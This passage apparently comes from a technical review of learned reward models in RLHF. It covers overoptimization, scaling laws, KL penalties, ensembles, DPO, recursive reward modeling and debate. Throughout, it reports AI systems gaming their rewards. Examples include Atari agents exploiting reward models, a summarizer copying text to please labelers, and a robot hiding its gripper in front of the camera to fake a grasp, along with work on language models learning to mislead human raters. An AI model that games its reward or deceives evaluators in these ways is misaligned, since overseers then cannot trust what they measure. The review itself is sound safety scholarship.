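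How quickly this works depends on how often raters see the exploit. Training ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, and the number of comparisons requested per round fell, as it had in 2017, from about 50 early on to about 5 by the end. If an exploit takes up 5% of play late in training, about one pair in ten includes it, so a rater would see it about once every two rounds. But human raters labeled clips only about every twelve rounds, so the agent had about 1.2 million steps to practice the exploit between labeling sessions.

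Continued feedback can't correct an error that the raters share. In Pong and Breakout, where a ball bounces off a paddle, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. With the resulting reward models, an agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters penalized deaths, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive.

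A frozen reward model may also never have captured the goal. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it. That policy can do well even if the reward model can't teach the task to a new policy. They found such failures in small grid-like problems and simulated control tasks, and their severity depended on the reward model's design and training data. This gives safety researchers a reason not to treat a good policy as proof that people have communicated their objective.

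### An old loop with a new purpose

The practice of catching exploits by collecting new comparisons during training predates the 2017 work. APRIL usually demonstrates a behavior that its model of the expert may be overrating. If the expert ranks that behavior below the previous best, refitting the model lowers the behavior's estimated value.

Inverse RL, as Akrour and colleagues describe it, also alternates between fitting a reward and optimizing a policy. It fits a reward to an expert's demonstration, finds the best policy for that reward, and then refits the reward so that this policy scores below the expert. Each round therefore finds behavior that the current reward overrates and lowers its score. Akrour and colleagues present their own loop as a way to reach a good policy with few questions.

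The safety motivation therefore gave a new justification for an existing loop of asking for comparisons during training. More importantly, it led to new experiments. "APRIL" never tested what happens when the questions stop, because its method depended on them. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) and Ibarz and colleagues did test this, and found a failure whose details nobody could have predicted.

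The schedule of questions shows that the second reason, the risk that the policy exploits the reward model, had little influence on the design. The policy gets better at finding flaws in the reward model as it improves, so a researcher worried mainly about exploitation would ask many questions late in training. The 2017 program asked the fewest questions then. Christiano and colleagues chose this schedule because they needed a good reward model at the start and some adjustment later.

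The choice of pairs did not target exploitation of the reward either. A rule that does came much later, in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). The method starts from a human-written reward that may be flawed. In a traffic simulation, for instance, rewarding average speed can lead cars to block the on-ramps. The method trains a policy on the written reward, then asks for comparisons between its behavior and that of a trusted but mediocre policy. Where the trained policy has found an exploit, the trusted one should look better.

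The program then learns a correction and adds it to the written reward. When the written reward ranks a pair correctly, the training keeps the correction near zero. When it ranks a pair wrongly, the program lowers the worse behavior's reward instead of raising the better one's, on the assumption that written rewards mostly fail by rewarding something too highly. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although a simulated rater again gave the answers.

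### Fixed and fresh comparisons for language models

Christiano and colleagues concluded from the Pong rallies that human feedback generally has to be interwoven with training. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), however, describes most existing language model pipelines as offline, meaning they learn from preferences collected beforehand. A fixed set is easier to use because nobody has to be available to make comparisons while the model trains. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which fresh comparisons often gave better results, but still defends work on methods that use fixed ones.

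Some developers collect comparisons in rounds, as Anthropic did for its 2022 assistant. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this protects against overoptimization. They trained a small language model for four rounds, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses, the larger reward model judged them, and a new reward model learned from the judgments.

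With one round of comparisons, the policy's true quality collapsed if training took it far enough from its starting point, but after four rounds it no longer did. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and nothing the researchers tried removed all of the overoptimization.

Two findings by Wolf and colleagues go against the 2017 method. The best reward models were trained on comparisons from every round, while the 2017 Atari reward model was trained on only the latest 3,000. The most reliable policies also restarted from the original model in each round. A policy that continued from the previous round could not recover once it had learned to exploit an early reward model, even with new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues worked with text and the 2017 team with games, so the 2017 choices may still have been right for Atari.

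Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the schedules directly in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) by training a nine-billion-parameter language model in four ways. The first used a fixed set of comparisons between the starting model's responses. The second collected new comparisons every 25,600 answers and retrained from scratch each time. The third updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 answers. The fourth did the same but also chose which pairs to ask about. With fewer than 20,000 answers, the fourth matched what the first achieved with 200,000. By extrapolation, the researchers project that a million answers could be as effective as a billion.

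The fourth method uses the 2017 rule. The program picks the pair for which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most about which one the rater will choose. For one prompt, which asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

Several differences may explain why disagreement helped here after failing on Atari. The ensemble has 100 members instead of 3, and each member includes a fixed random network that helps keep the members' predictions different where there is no data. The current policy generates 16 responses to the same prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. Every comparison is therefore about current behavior, which rules out the stale clips that Hu and colleagues had criticized disagreement for picking.

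*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that asking about the current policy is limiting because raters can judge only what the model produces. This limit had already appeared in Atari, where agents trained from comparisons alone, without an expert's recorded games, made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye because they never did anything worth preferring.

Nor does continuous feedback make training stable. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improve for a while and then "tank". Their own update makes a response more likely in proportion to

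p − ½ + ε

where p is the predicted probability that a rater would prefer it to the alternative, and ε is a small positive constant. Without ε, the policy collapsed unless they slowed down the training or went back to an earlier version.

One paper introduces efficient exploration as "a cornerstone on the path to safe artificial superintelligence", but it measures success by how often the simulated rater prefers the trained model after a given number of answers. Akrour and colleagues measured success in much the same way in 2012, by how good a policy they could get from a given number of rankings.

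## How far a learned reward can be optimized

Good comparisons make a reward model more accurate, but no practical number of them makes it perfect, so a policy can still overoptimize it. The third thing the safety motive may have added is explicit attention to this problem.

### A warning from 2016

Amodei and colleagues warned that a learned reward that depends on many variables might be open to hacking if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". They reasoned that some goals depend on abstract ideas, such as whether a room is tidy, and that a designer would probably need a neural network to recognize them. Researchers already knew that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make such a network misread it.

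The Atari reward model of 2017 could easily make such errors, because it read 28,224 numbers (four screen images of 84 by 84 pixels) and learned from only 5,500 comparisons.

Amodei and colleagues also thought the reward function was at a disadvantage, because it can't respond to attempts to game it, while the learning system may be a powerful agent. They suggested capping the reward, combining several rewards, and training a second agent to search for situations that the first one rates highly and a person would not. They also proposed fitting the reward model in advance and then fixing it, so that the agent can't influence it. They warned that this might create other weaknesses, and Ibarz and colleagues found such weaknesses when they tested frozen reward models two years later.

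### Older versions of the problem

People in other fields had run into the same problem. Amodei and colleagues describe an advertising program that shows popular ads in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, so an ad that was briefly popular can stay on top permanently. The company wanted clicks to measure which ads are useful, but the program's own choices distort that measure. Amodei and colleagues thought this did little harm, because a company can catch the fault in testing, or else loses only some revenue before it replaces the program.

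Web publishers optimized for search rankings that were supposed to measure relevance, filling pages with popular search terms and trading links. Search companies kept revising their formulas in response, much as continued feedback revises a reward model.

Roboticists faced a closer counterpart to this problem when they trained robots inside learned models of physics. Practicing in a model learned from its own data saves a robot wear, but the robot may learn movements that work only because the model is wrong. Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen designed their 2011 method, PILCO, to reduce this problem, which they called model bias. Their physics model estimates its own uncertainty, and the robot accounts for this when planning.

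The same problem arises within RL itself. Many algorithms estimate the value of each action and then take the highest estimate. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average, so the agent overestimates the reward it will get. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) mentions a 2015 method called G-learning that counters this by penalizing a policy for moving away from uniformly random choice.

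The general concern was therefore old, and so was the idea of limiting a policy because its estimates can't be trusted. Safety researchers applied this concern to rewards learned from people's preferences, where the earlier methods described so far had not treated it as a separate problem. Overoptimization is also harder to detect with these rewards. A roboticist can run the policy on the real robot and see whether it falls over, but someone has to ask people again to find out whether a policy has overoptimized a model of human judgment.

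### Labelers who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI moved the method from games to text. They started with GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model that already wrote fairly fluent text. Labelers repeatedly picked the best of four outputs. After 5,000 of these choices, the model had learned to continue stories in a cheerful tone, and labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

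Summaries went less well. With 60,000 labels for each of two tasks, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the text. It copied 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles, though it skipped greetings and other filler at the start. Labelers liked the results, judging by the share of comparisons the trained model won.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
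|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96% | 91% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time but preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summaries, so the model is probably not a great summarizer. Ziegler and colleagues give two possible reasons why labelers favored copying. The first is that the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each task, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The second possible reason is that labelers can check for copying quickly, so those who mostly did that could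 work fast.

The fault here was in the labels, because the reward model had learned what the labelers chose, and they didn't choose what the researchers wanted. Longer training would not have lowered the measured quality, because the same pool of labelers measured it, a practice that Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". They also blame collecting labels online, which Christiano and colleagues had recommended partly to protect against exploitation. Labels had to come back so fast that their quality was hard to check, and nobody caught the copying in time.

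### A penalty for drifting

Ziegler and colleagues also had to keep the text readable. They trained the policy on a modified reward,

R = r − λ log(π / ρ)

where r is the reward model's score for a response, π is the probability that the current policy gives that response, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. If the trained policy is 20 times as likely as the original model to write a certain summary, the logarithm is 3.0, and with λ = 0.1 the summary loses 0.3 of its reward. Averaged over everything the policy writes, log(π / ρ) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the original model, and its unit is the nat.

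In a test that left out the penalty and used an automatic sentiment score as the reward, the policy produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The strings scored well as cheerful text but were nonsense.

An accident showed that the penalty can keep text fluent while the policy optimizes for the wrong goal. A coding mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues explain that reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. With both reversed, the policy wrote natural sentences that were as bad as possible by the labelers' standards, which meant sexually explicit text whatever the starting point. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

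### Better summaries, then worse ones

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) collected labels in large batches instead of online, and their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers then asked how far a policy can optimize a reward model before the model's scores become useless.

To find out, they trained policies with different values of λ against an earlier version of their reward model. A smaller λ lets the policy move further from where it started. In their main series of models with 1.3 billion parameters, the policy ended 1.8 nats from its starting point at λ = 0.35, 3.8 nats at 0.10, and about 19 nats at 0.05. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with ones that people had written.

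Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimization increased, the labelers' preference for the summaries fell further below what the reward model predicted, until a higher predicted reward meant a worse summary.

A policy 250 nats from its starting point wrote long, badly written summaries in a peculiar style, though they still gave the rough gist of each post. Its summary of a post by a Reddit user in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of a post about a broken fridge and one about a roommate's rent used nearly the same words, including a plea for help at the end. The researchers' final policies stayed 14 to 18 nats from where they started.

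The reward model's bias toward longer summaries probably contributed. Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries that labelers had improved by shortening them. Other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward model with ROUGE, a metric that scores a summary by how much of its wording matches a human-written summary. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score. When they selected by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by the reward model. Paulus, Xiong and Socher had noticed in 2017 that training on ROUGE can harm summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2019 robotics project that saw similar behavior in learned rewards. Engineers outside safety research had therefore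 already noticed overoptimization, and the curve for human preferences was a new measurement of it.

### A reward model in place of people

Human labels are too expensive for mapping such curves in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. Its scores count as the truth by definition. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Earlier work used a synthetic oracle to answer queries, and here the oracle also measures the damage from over-optimization.

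They optimized in two ways. One was ordinary RL. The other, called best-of-n, needs no training: the model writes n responses, and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model has a simple formula,

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R(d) be the average gold score at that distance, counted from 0 for the original model. The scale is set so that gold scores have a variance of 1. Two curves fit the results:

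best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and on the size of the proxy and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero, which is at d = α / (2β).

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, which are illustrative values rather than measured ones, the gold score peaks at d = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, where it equals 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8. The KL divergence at the peak is 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 148 responses.

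| Responses to choose from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

For RL, the peak is at d = exp(α / β − 1), and its height is β times that distance.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000, so it was a true prediction. The evidence for the RL formula is weaker, because they picked it from several candidates for its fit. It also can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

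A larger proxy had a smaller β, so a policy could train against it for longer. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

The larger policy did not overoptimize noticeably sooner, as it should have if better optimizers find more flaws in the reward. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, which a more capable system might do.

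### Why the score falls

Gao and colleagues use a classification of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. Random noise in the proxy explains part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.25, a response with a proxy score of 2.5 has an expected gold score of 2.5 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 2.0. Harder selection still raises the expected gold score, though by less than it raises the proxy score, so this kind of noise can't make quality go down.

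The fall needs another explanation, most likely that the policy starts producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores, and the policy will go on lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Amodei and colleagues had predicted something close to this, and in this example length is the dimension along which the learned reward is too high.

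One question in the study was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing among ten responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Among 100 responses, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, though a person would presumably prefer the sponge.

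The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it can't detect mistakes that the gold model shares with its labelers. For example, it would not have revealed that Ziegler and colleagues' labelers were rewarding copying.

Even so, this work seems more original than most of what the safety motive produced. John Schulman co-wrote both the 2016 warning and the 2022 measurements, and Gao and colleagues say that such studies could be critical for avoiding dangerous misalignment in future systems. A developer without that worry would also want to know when to stop training, but would only need the answer for one product. Someone worried about future systems has more reason to study how overoptimization changes in general with the size of the models.

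### Where the KL penalty came from

The usual remedy, maximizing the reward while staying close to a given policy, is much older than its use in RLHF. Control theorists have studied it since at least 2007 under the name KL control. In robotics, Peters and colleagues published relative entropy policy search in 2010 (relative entropy is another name for KL divergence). It limits how far each update can move the robot's policy from the behavior that produced the latest data. The survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) traces this method and two by Schulman and colleagues, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), to the same principle.

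Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann's 2016 method used relative entropy policy search, so preference-based RL already had a KL limit before safety researchers began working on it. Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots with TRPO, which also has a KL limit.

These limits keep learning stable by restricting each training step, but the policy can still end up far from where it started. Suppose each of 100 updates moves the policy 0.01 nats from the previous version, always in the same direction. Distance, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, then grows by about 0.1 per update and reaches 10, a divergence of 100 nats from the start. The policy controlling the Hopper leg had to change a lot because it began with random movements that nobody would want to preserve.

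Limiting the total distance from a starting point is useful only if that starting point is worth staying near. In 2016, Jaques and colleagues had such a starting point in a network trained on melodies, though its tunes wandered without structure. They used RL to reward it for following rules of music theory while penalizing its KL divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. Listeners found the retrained network's melodies significantly more pleasing. The researchers used much the same method on a network that writes out chemical structures, rewarding it for molecules that resemble drugs.

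Jaques and colleagues wrote that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", and they wanted to keep what the network had learned from data in case the reward was incomplete or wrong. *Sequence Tutor* therefore guards against optimizing an imperfect reward too far, though its motive was better music and molecules. Ziegler and colleagues credit Jaques and colleagues for the penalty, and add that with a learned reward it also keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid.

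On the scale used for the other parts of the method, the KL penalty was *inherited* and then partly *reframed*. Its move into RLHF depended on pretrained language models because they already write well and could lose that ability by drifting, whereas the 2017 robots had no initial skill to lose.

### What the penalty does and does not do

With the penalty in place, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

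ρ × exp(r / λ)

Under a KL penalty with weight λ, a response that the original model would never write stays impossible. One that it would write once in a million tries needs a reward lead of λ × log(1,000,000) = 13.8λ to become as likely as its ordinary answer. That lead is 4.8 points at λ = 0.35 but only 0.7 at λ = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues chose, and a reward model can easily be wrong by 0.7. The penalty discourages strange responses, but the policy will still produce one if the reward model overrates it enough.

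Gao and colleagues trained with several strengths of the KL penalty and compared gold scores at the same KL divergence. The gold score at a given divergence did not depend on the penalty, so a stronger penalty acted like stopping training early. The proxy score at a given divergence did rise with the penalty, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They therefore left the penalty out of all their other experiments, though they caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

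PPO, their RL algorithm, also has a built-in limit on how much each step can change the policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and the researchers don't know why. The two limits have different purposes, but the one designed for stability may also help prevent overoptimization.

The distance a policy has moved from its starting point is an imperfect measure of danger. RL moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling does to reach the same quality. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, or change only slightly but in a harmful way.

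Gao and colleagues also worked out what fresh comparisons should add. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time and the same α and β. Under the RL curve, its final gold score is higher by

β × d × log k

than it would be in one round. With β = 0.2, d = 4.5 and four rounds, the gain is 0.2 × 4.5 × 1.39 = 1.25. The formula promises endless gains from more rounds, which the researchers say can't hold forever, and in Wolf and colleagues' experiment the gains did level off.

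### Several reward models at once

Amodei and colleagues had proposed combining several rewards by taking their average, minimum or a quantile. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained their policies on the average of the three reward models that they also used to choose questions.

Taking the minimum score across reward models guards better against a flaw in one model than taking the average. Suppose three reward models score an ordinary summary 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and a strange one 5.0, 0.2 and 0.1. The strange summary has the higher average, 1.8 to 1.1, but the lower minimum, 0.1 to 1.0. PILCO had used the same principle in 2011 by having a robot account for uncertainty in its model.

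Later work on language models supports the idea within limits. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimization. According to the second study's title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Amodei and colleagues had given one reason in 2016, which is that some bad behaviors affect all the rewards in the same way. If all three models learn from labelers who reward copying, they will all score copying highly, so the minimum will also be high.

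Ensembles thus resemble the KL penalty. Safety researchers took a general technique for coping with uncertain models and pointed it at the reward.

### Optimizing without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. If that policy π gives each response a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r / λ), taking logarithms gives

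r = λ log(π / ρ) + a constant

The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one compares two of them. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the predicted probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), where D = λ log(π₁ / ρ₁) − λ log(π₂ / ρ₂)

The program then adjusts the language model itself until these predictions match the recorded choices. Say λ = 0.1, and training has made the preferred response three times as likely as before and the other half as likely. Then D = 0.1 × (1.10 + 0.69) = 0.18, and P, the predicted probability that the preferred response is chosen, is only 0.54, so further training would still widen the gap. Training uses no RL, and the model never writes a response during it.

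In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), including Bradley Knox of TAMER, tested whether overoptimization disappears when there is no reward model. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants of it, each with seven values of λ. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

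Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When they were free to move far, quality peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost at once. Gao's RL curve fit these results well, but a simple parabola in d fit about as well. Correcting for the models' known tendency to write longer and longer answers did not eliminate overoptimization.

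Direct methods such as DPO train the policy on recorded comparisons without a separate reward model, so the decline in quality can't literally come from the policy searching for flaws in one. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the training objective, which fixes how the policy should rank the recorded responses but constrains little else that the model might write. One variant, IPO, penalizes the policy for separating two responses by more than a set margin. It overoptimized less, and showed little or no overoptimization at the largest model size.

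### How many comparisons support how much optimization

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The policy knows nothing about these rewards except what M comparisons reveal, and it may move at most K nats from its reference. They prove that its average gain is at most

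σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to any one prompt. They also prove that a suitable method gets within a constant factor of this limit.

Suppose σ = 1, one response in a thousand is relevant, and M = 300,000. The useful budget for a policy is then log(1 + 600), or about 6.4 nats. A smaller budget leaves possible gains unused, while going further brings no gain and risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful budget by only 2.3 nats, to 8.7.

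The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they chose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest gold score. These peaks grew in proportion to the square root of log M, apart from a constant, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the data support very slow growth more clearly than they support the exact formula. The pattern still held, with a slightly looser fit, when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

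Best-of-n has a practical advantage here because its distance from the original model grows slowly. Choosing among 8,192 responses gives a distance of 8.0 nats, and doubling the number adds only about 0.7. A company that uses best-of-n to answer users also pays to generate every response it discards, which limits how hard it will optimize. With RL, the company pays for optimization once, during training, and there is no such limit. Aouad and colleagues didn't test RL training or human labels, and they expect long-running agents to make the problem worse.

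By 2026 the concern had become textbook material. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches that a high reward-model score is not enough and that developers should also check the finished system with new human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) mentions eventual overoptimization in its background section as a known result of training against reward models.

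Some robots now learn from general-purpose reward models that judge from video whether a task succeeded. *CriticHack* (2026) cites a finding that one of these models, RoboReward, gives credit when the robot handles the wrong object. The paper also reports that an evaluation can miss a visual reward model's errors even though they occur in the cases that optimization makes more common.

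## When people cannot judge the behavior

A reward model can predict people's choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behavior if the people chose wrongly. Earlier researchers rarely had to worry about this because their raters could see whether a car had reached the top of a hill or a pole had stayed up. In 2017, a robot learned to exploit its raters' limited view by placing its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

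### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's post announcing the 2017 work describes a robot that, while learning to grasp objects, put its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Amodei and colleagues had imagined a cleaning robot that shuts its own eyes, but this robot interfered with the view of the people judging it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help raters estimate depth.

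The raters made this mistake because a gripper in front of an object looks much like a gripper around it on a flat video, not because they were careless. A hundred more raters would probably have made the same choice. If raters can't tell a fake grasp from a real one, the reward model scores them alike, and RL favors whichever is quicker. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and the reward model gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the robot appears to hold the object. If a fake grasp takes 20 steps to set up and a real one takes 100, the total discounted reward is about 108 for the fake and 48 for the real one (at γ = 0.995).

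The white lines changed only what raters saw, not the learning algorithm. A fix like this works only after someone notices the trick. Noticing it was probably easy here, because the researchers could check where the gripper was.

### Errors that training seeks out

Akrour and colleagues modeled limited rater competence in 2014, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for random slips, but neither model covers this case. A real grasp is far better than a fake one, but a rater who can't tell them apart will choose wrongly about half the time, much more often than either model predicts. Both models also treat error as a property of the rater, whereas here the policy produced more and more of the one behavior that the rater misjudged.

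*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three things that people easily confuse: what they really want, what a person with limited time approves of, and what the reward model predicts. Overoptimization usually exploits a gap between what the reward model predicts and what the person approves of. The output tends to look bad, like the garbled summary of the gymnastics post, so a reader can reject it.

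A policy sees only the reward model's score during training, so it is harder for the policy to exploit the gap between a person's judgment and the truth. Such exploitation is also harder to catch, because whoever checks the result may make the same mistakes. The labelers in the study by Ziegler and colleagues made this kind of mistake when they rewarded copying, although copying is easy to spot once someone looks for it.

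### Agents that help people judge agents

In 2018, members of both groups behind the 2017 paper proposed ways to help raters with work they can't judge alone. At DeepMind, Jan Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They intended it for tasks such as writing machine code or managing a corporate network, and for changes whose effects appear late, such as introducing a gene into an ecosystem.

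People first use ordinary reward modeling to train an agent on a task they can judge. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task. The first agent might summarize a large amount of data, solve a part of the problem that a person has split off, or examine the second agent's internals. With this help, people give the feedback that trains the second agent's reward model, and the second agent can then help them judge a third.

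Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging a novel takes a long time because someone has to read the whole book. Assistants could summarize the plot, follow the development of the characters and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train an assistant for it in the usual way. The user would then judge the novel using the assistants' reports.

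The scheme assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging the answer is as hard as finding it. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to invent.

Leike and colleagues also name two ways the scheme could fail. If the user forgets to have some aspect of the novel assessed, the next agent may push that aspect in any direction. Mistakes could also build up from one agent to the next. If each assistant had a 5% chance of introducing a serious mistake and nothing corrected it, a chain of ten would stay free of serious mistakes only about 60% of the time. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors grow or shrink, and they warn against treating the proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment.

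The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds that better feedback alone can't prevent deceptive behavior, and that people may also need tools for looking inside the agent and the reward model.

### Two agents and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much people can do unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They can't demonstrate others, such as a backflip, but they can recognize when one is done well, and the 2017 method applies to these. For harder tasks, a person may need someone to point out the flaws in an answer, then the flaws in those objections, and so on.

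In a debate, two agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent said the most useful true things, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. If Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, Bali may sound better. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that a faster passport service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last disputed point and doesn't need to compare every advantage of the two places.

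In theory, a debate can settle questions far too large for the judge to check alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers up to a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half. Her two counts have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

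People still choose between two alternatives, but they now compare arguments instead of behavior. To save people's time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judges' verdicts, as in the 2017 work. The plan depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment on images of handwritten digits, with a small neural network as the judge instead of a person. The judge had learned to recognize a digit from six of its bright pixels, chosen at random, and was right 59.4% of the time. Two programs then saw the whole image and took turns revealing a bright pixel to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could pick whichever false digit worked best. When the liar didn't have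 to name its digit in advance, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time.

The same experiment shows how errors change when a program looks for them. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were scattered over many digits. The liar, like the gripper, exploited what the judge could not see. It succeeded mostly with 8 and 9, since the bright pixels of a 5 can also fit an 8. An honest program could have refuted the claim that a 5 was an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but the rules didn't allow it.

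People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and Irving and colleagues worried that a short debate may not overcome this bias. A debate also covers only one line of argument, so an honest agent may rely on a premise that both agents accept but the judge doesn't. Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence are hard to judge too, because refuting one piece may sway the judge too much.

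The theory of debate was also limited by its assumption that the honest agent could carry out an exponentially long computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules that let an honest agent win with a computation of manageable length, even against a dishonest agent that computes for exponentially longer.

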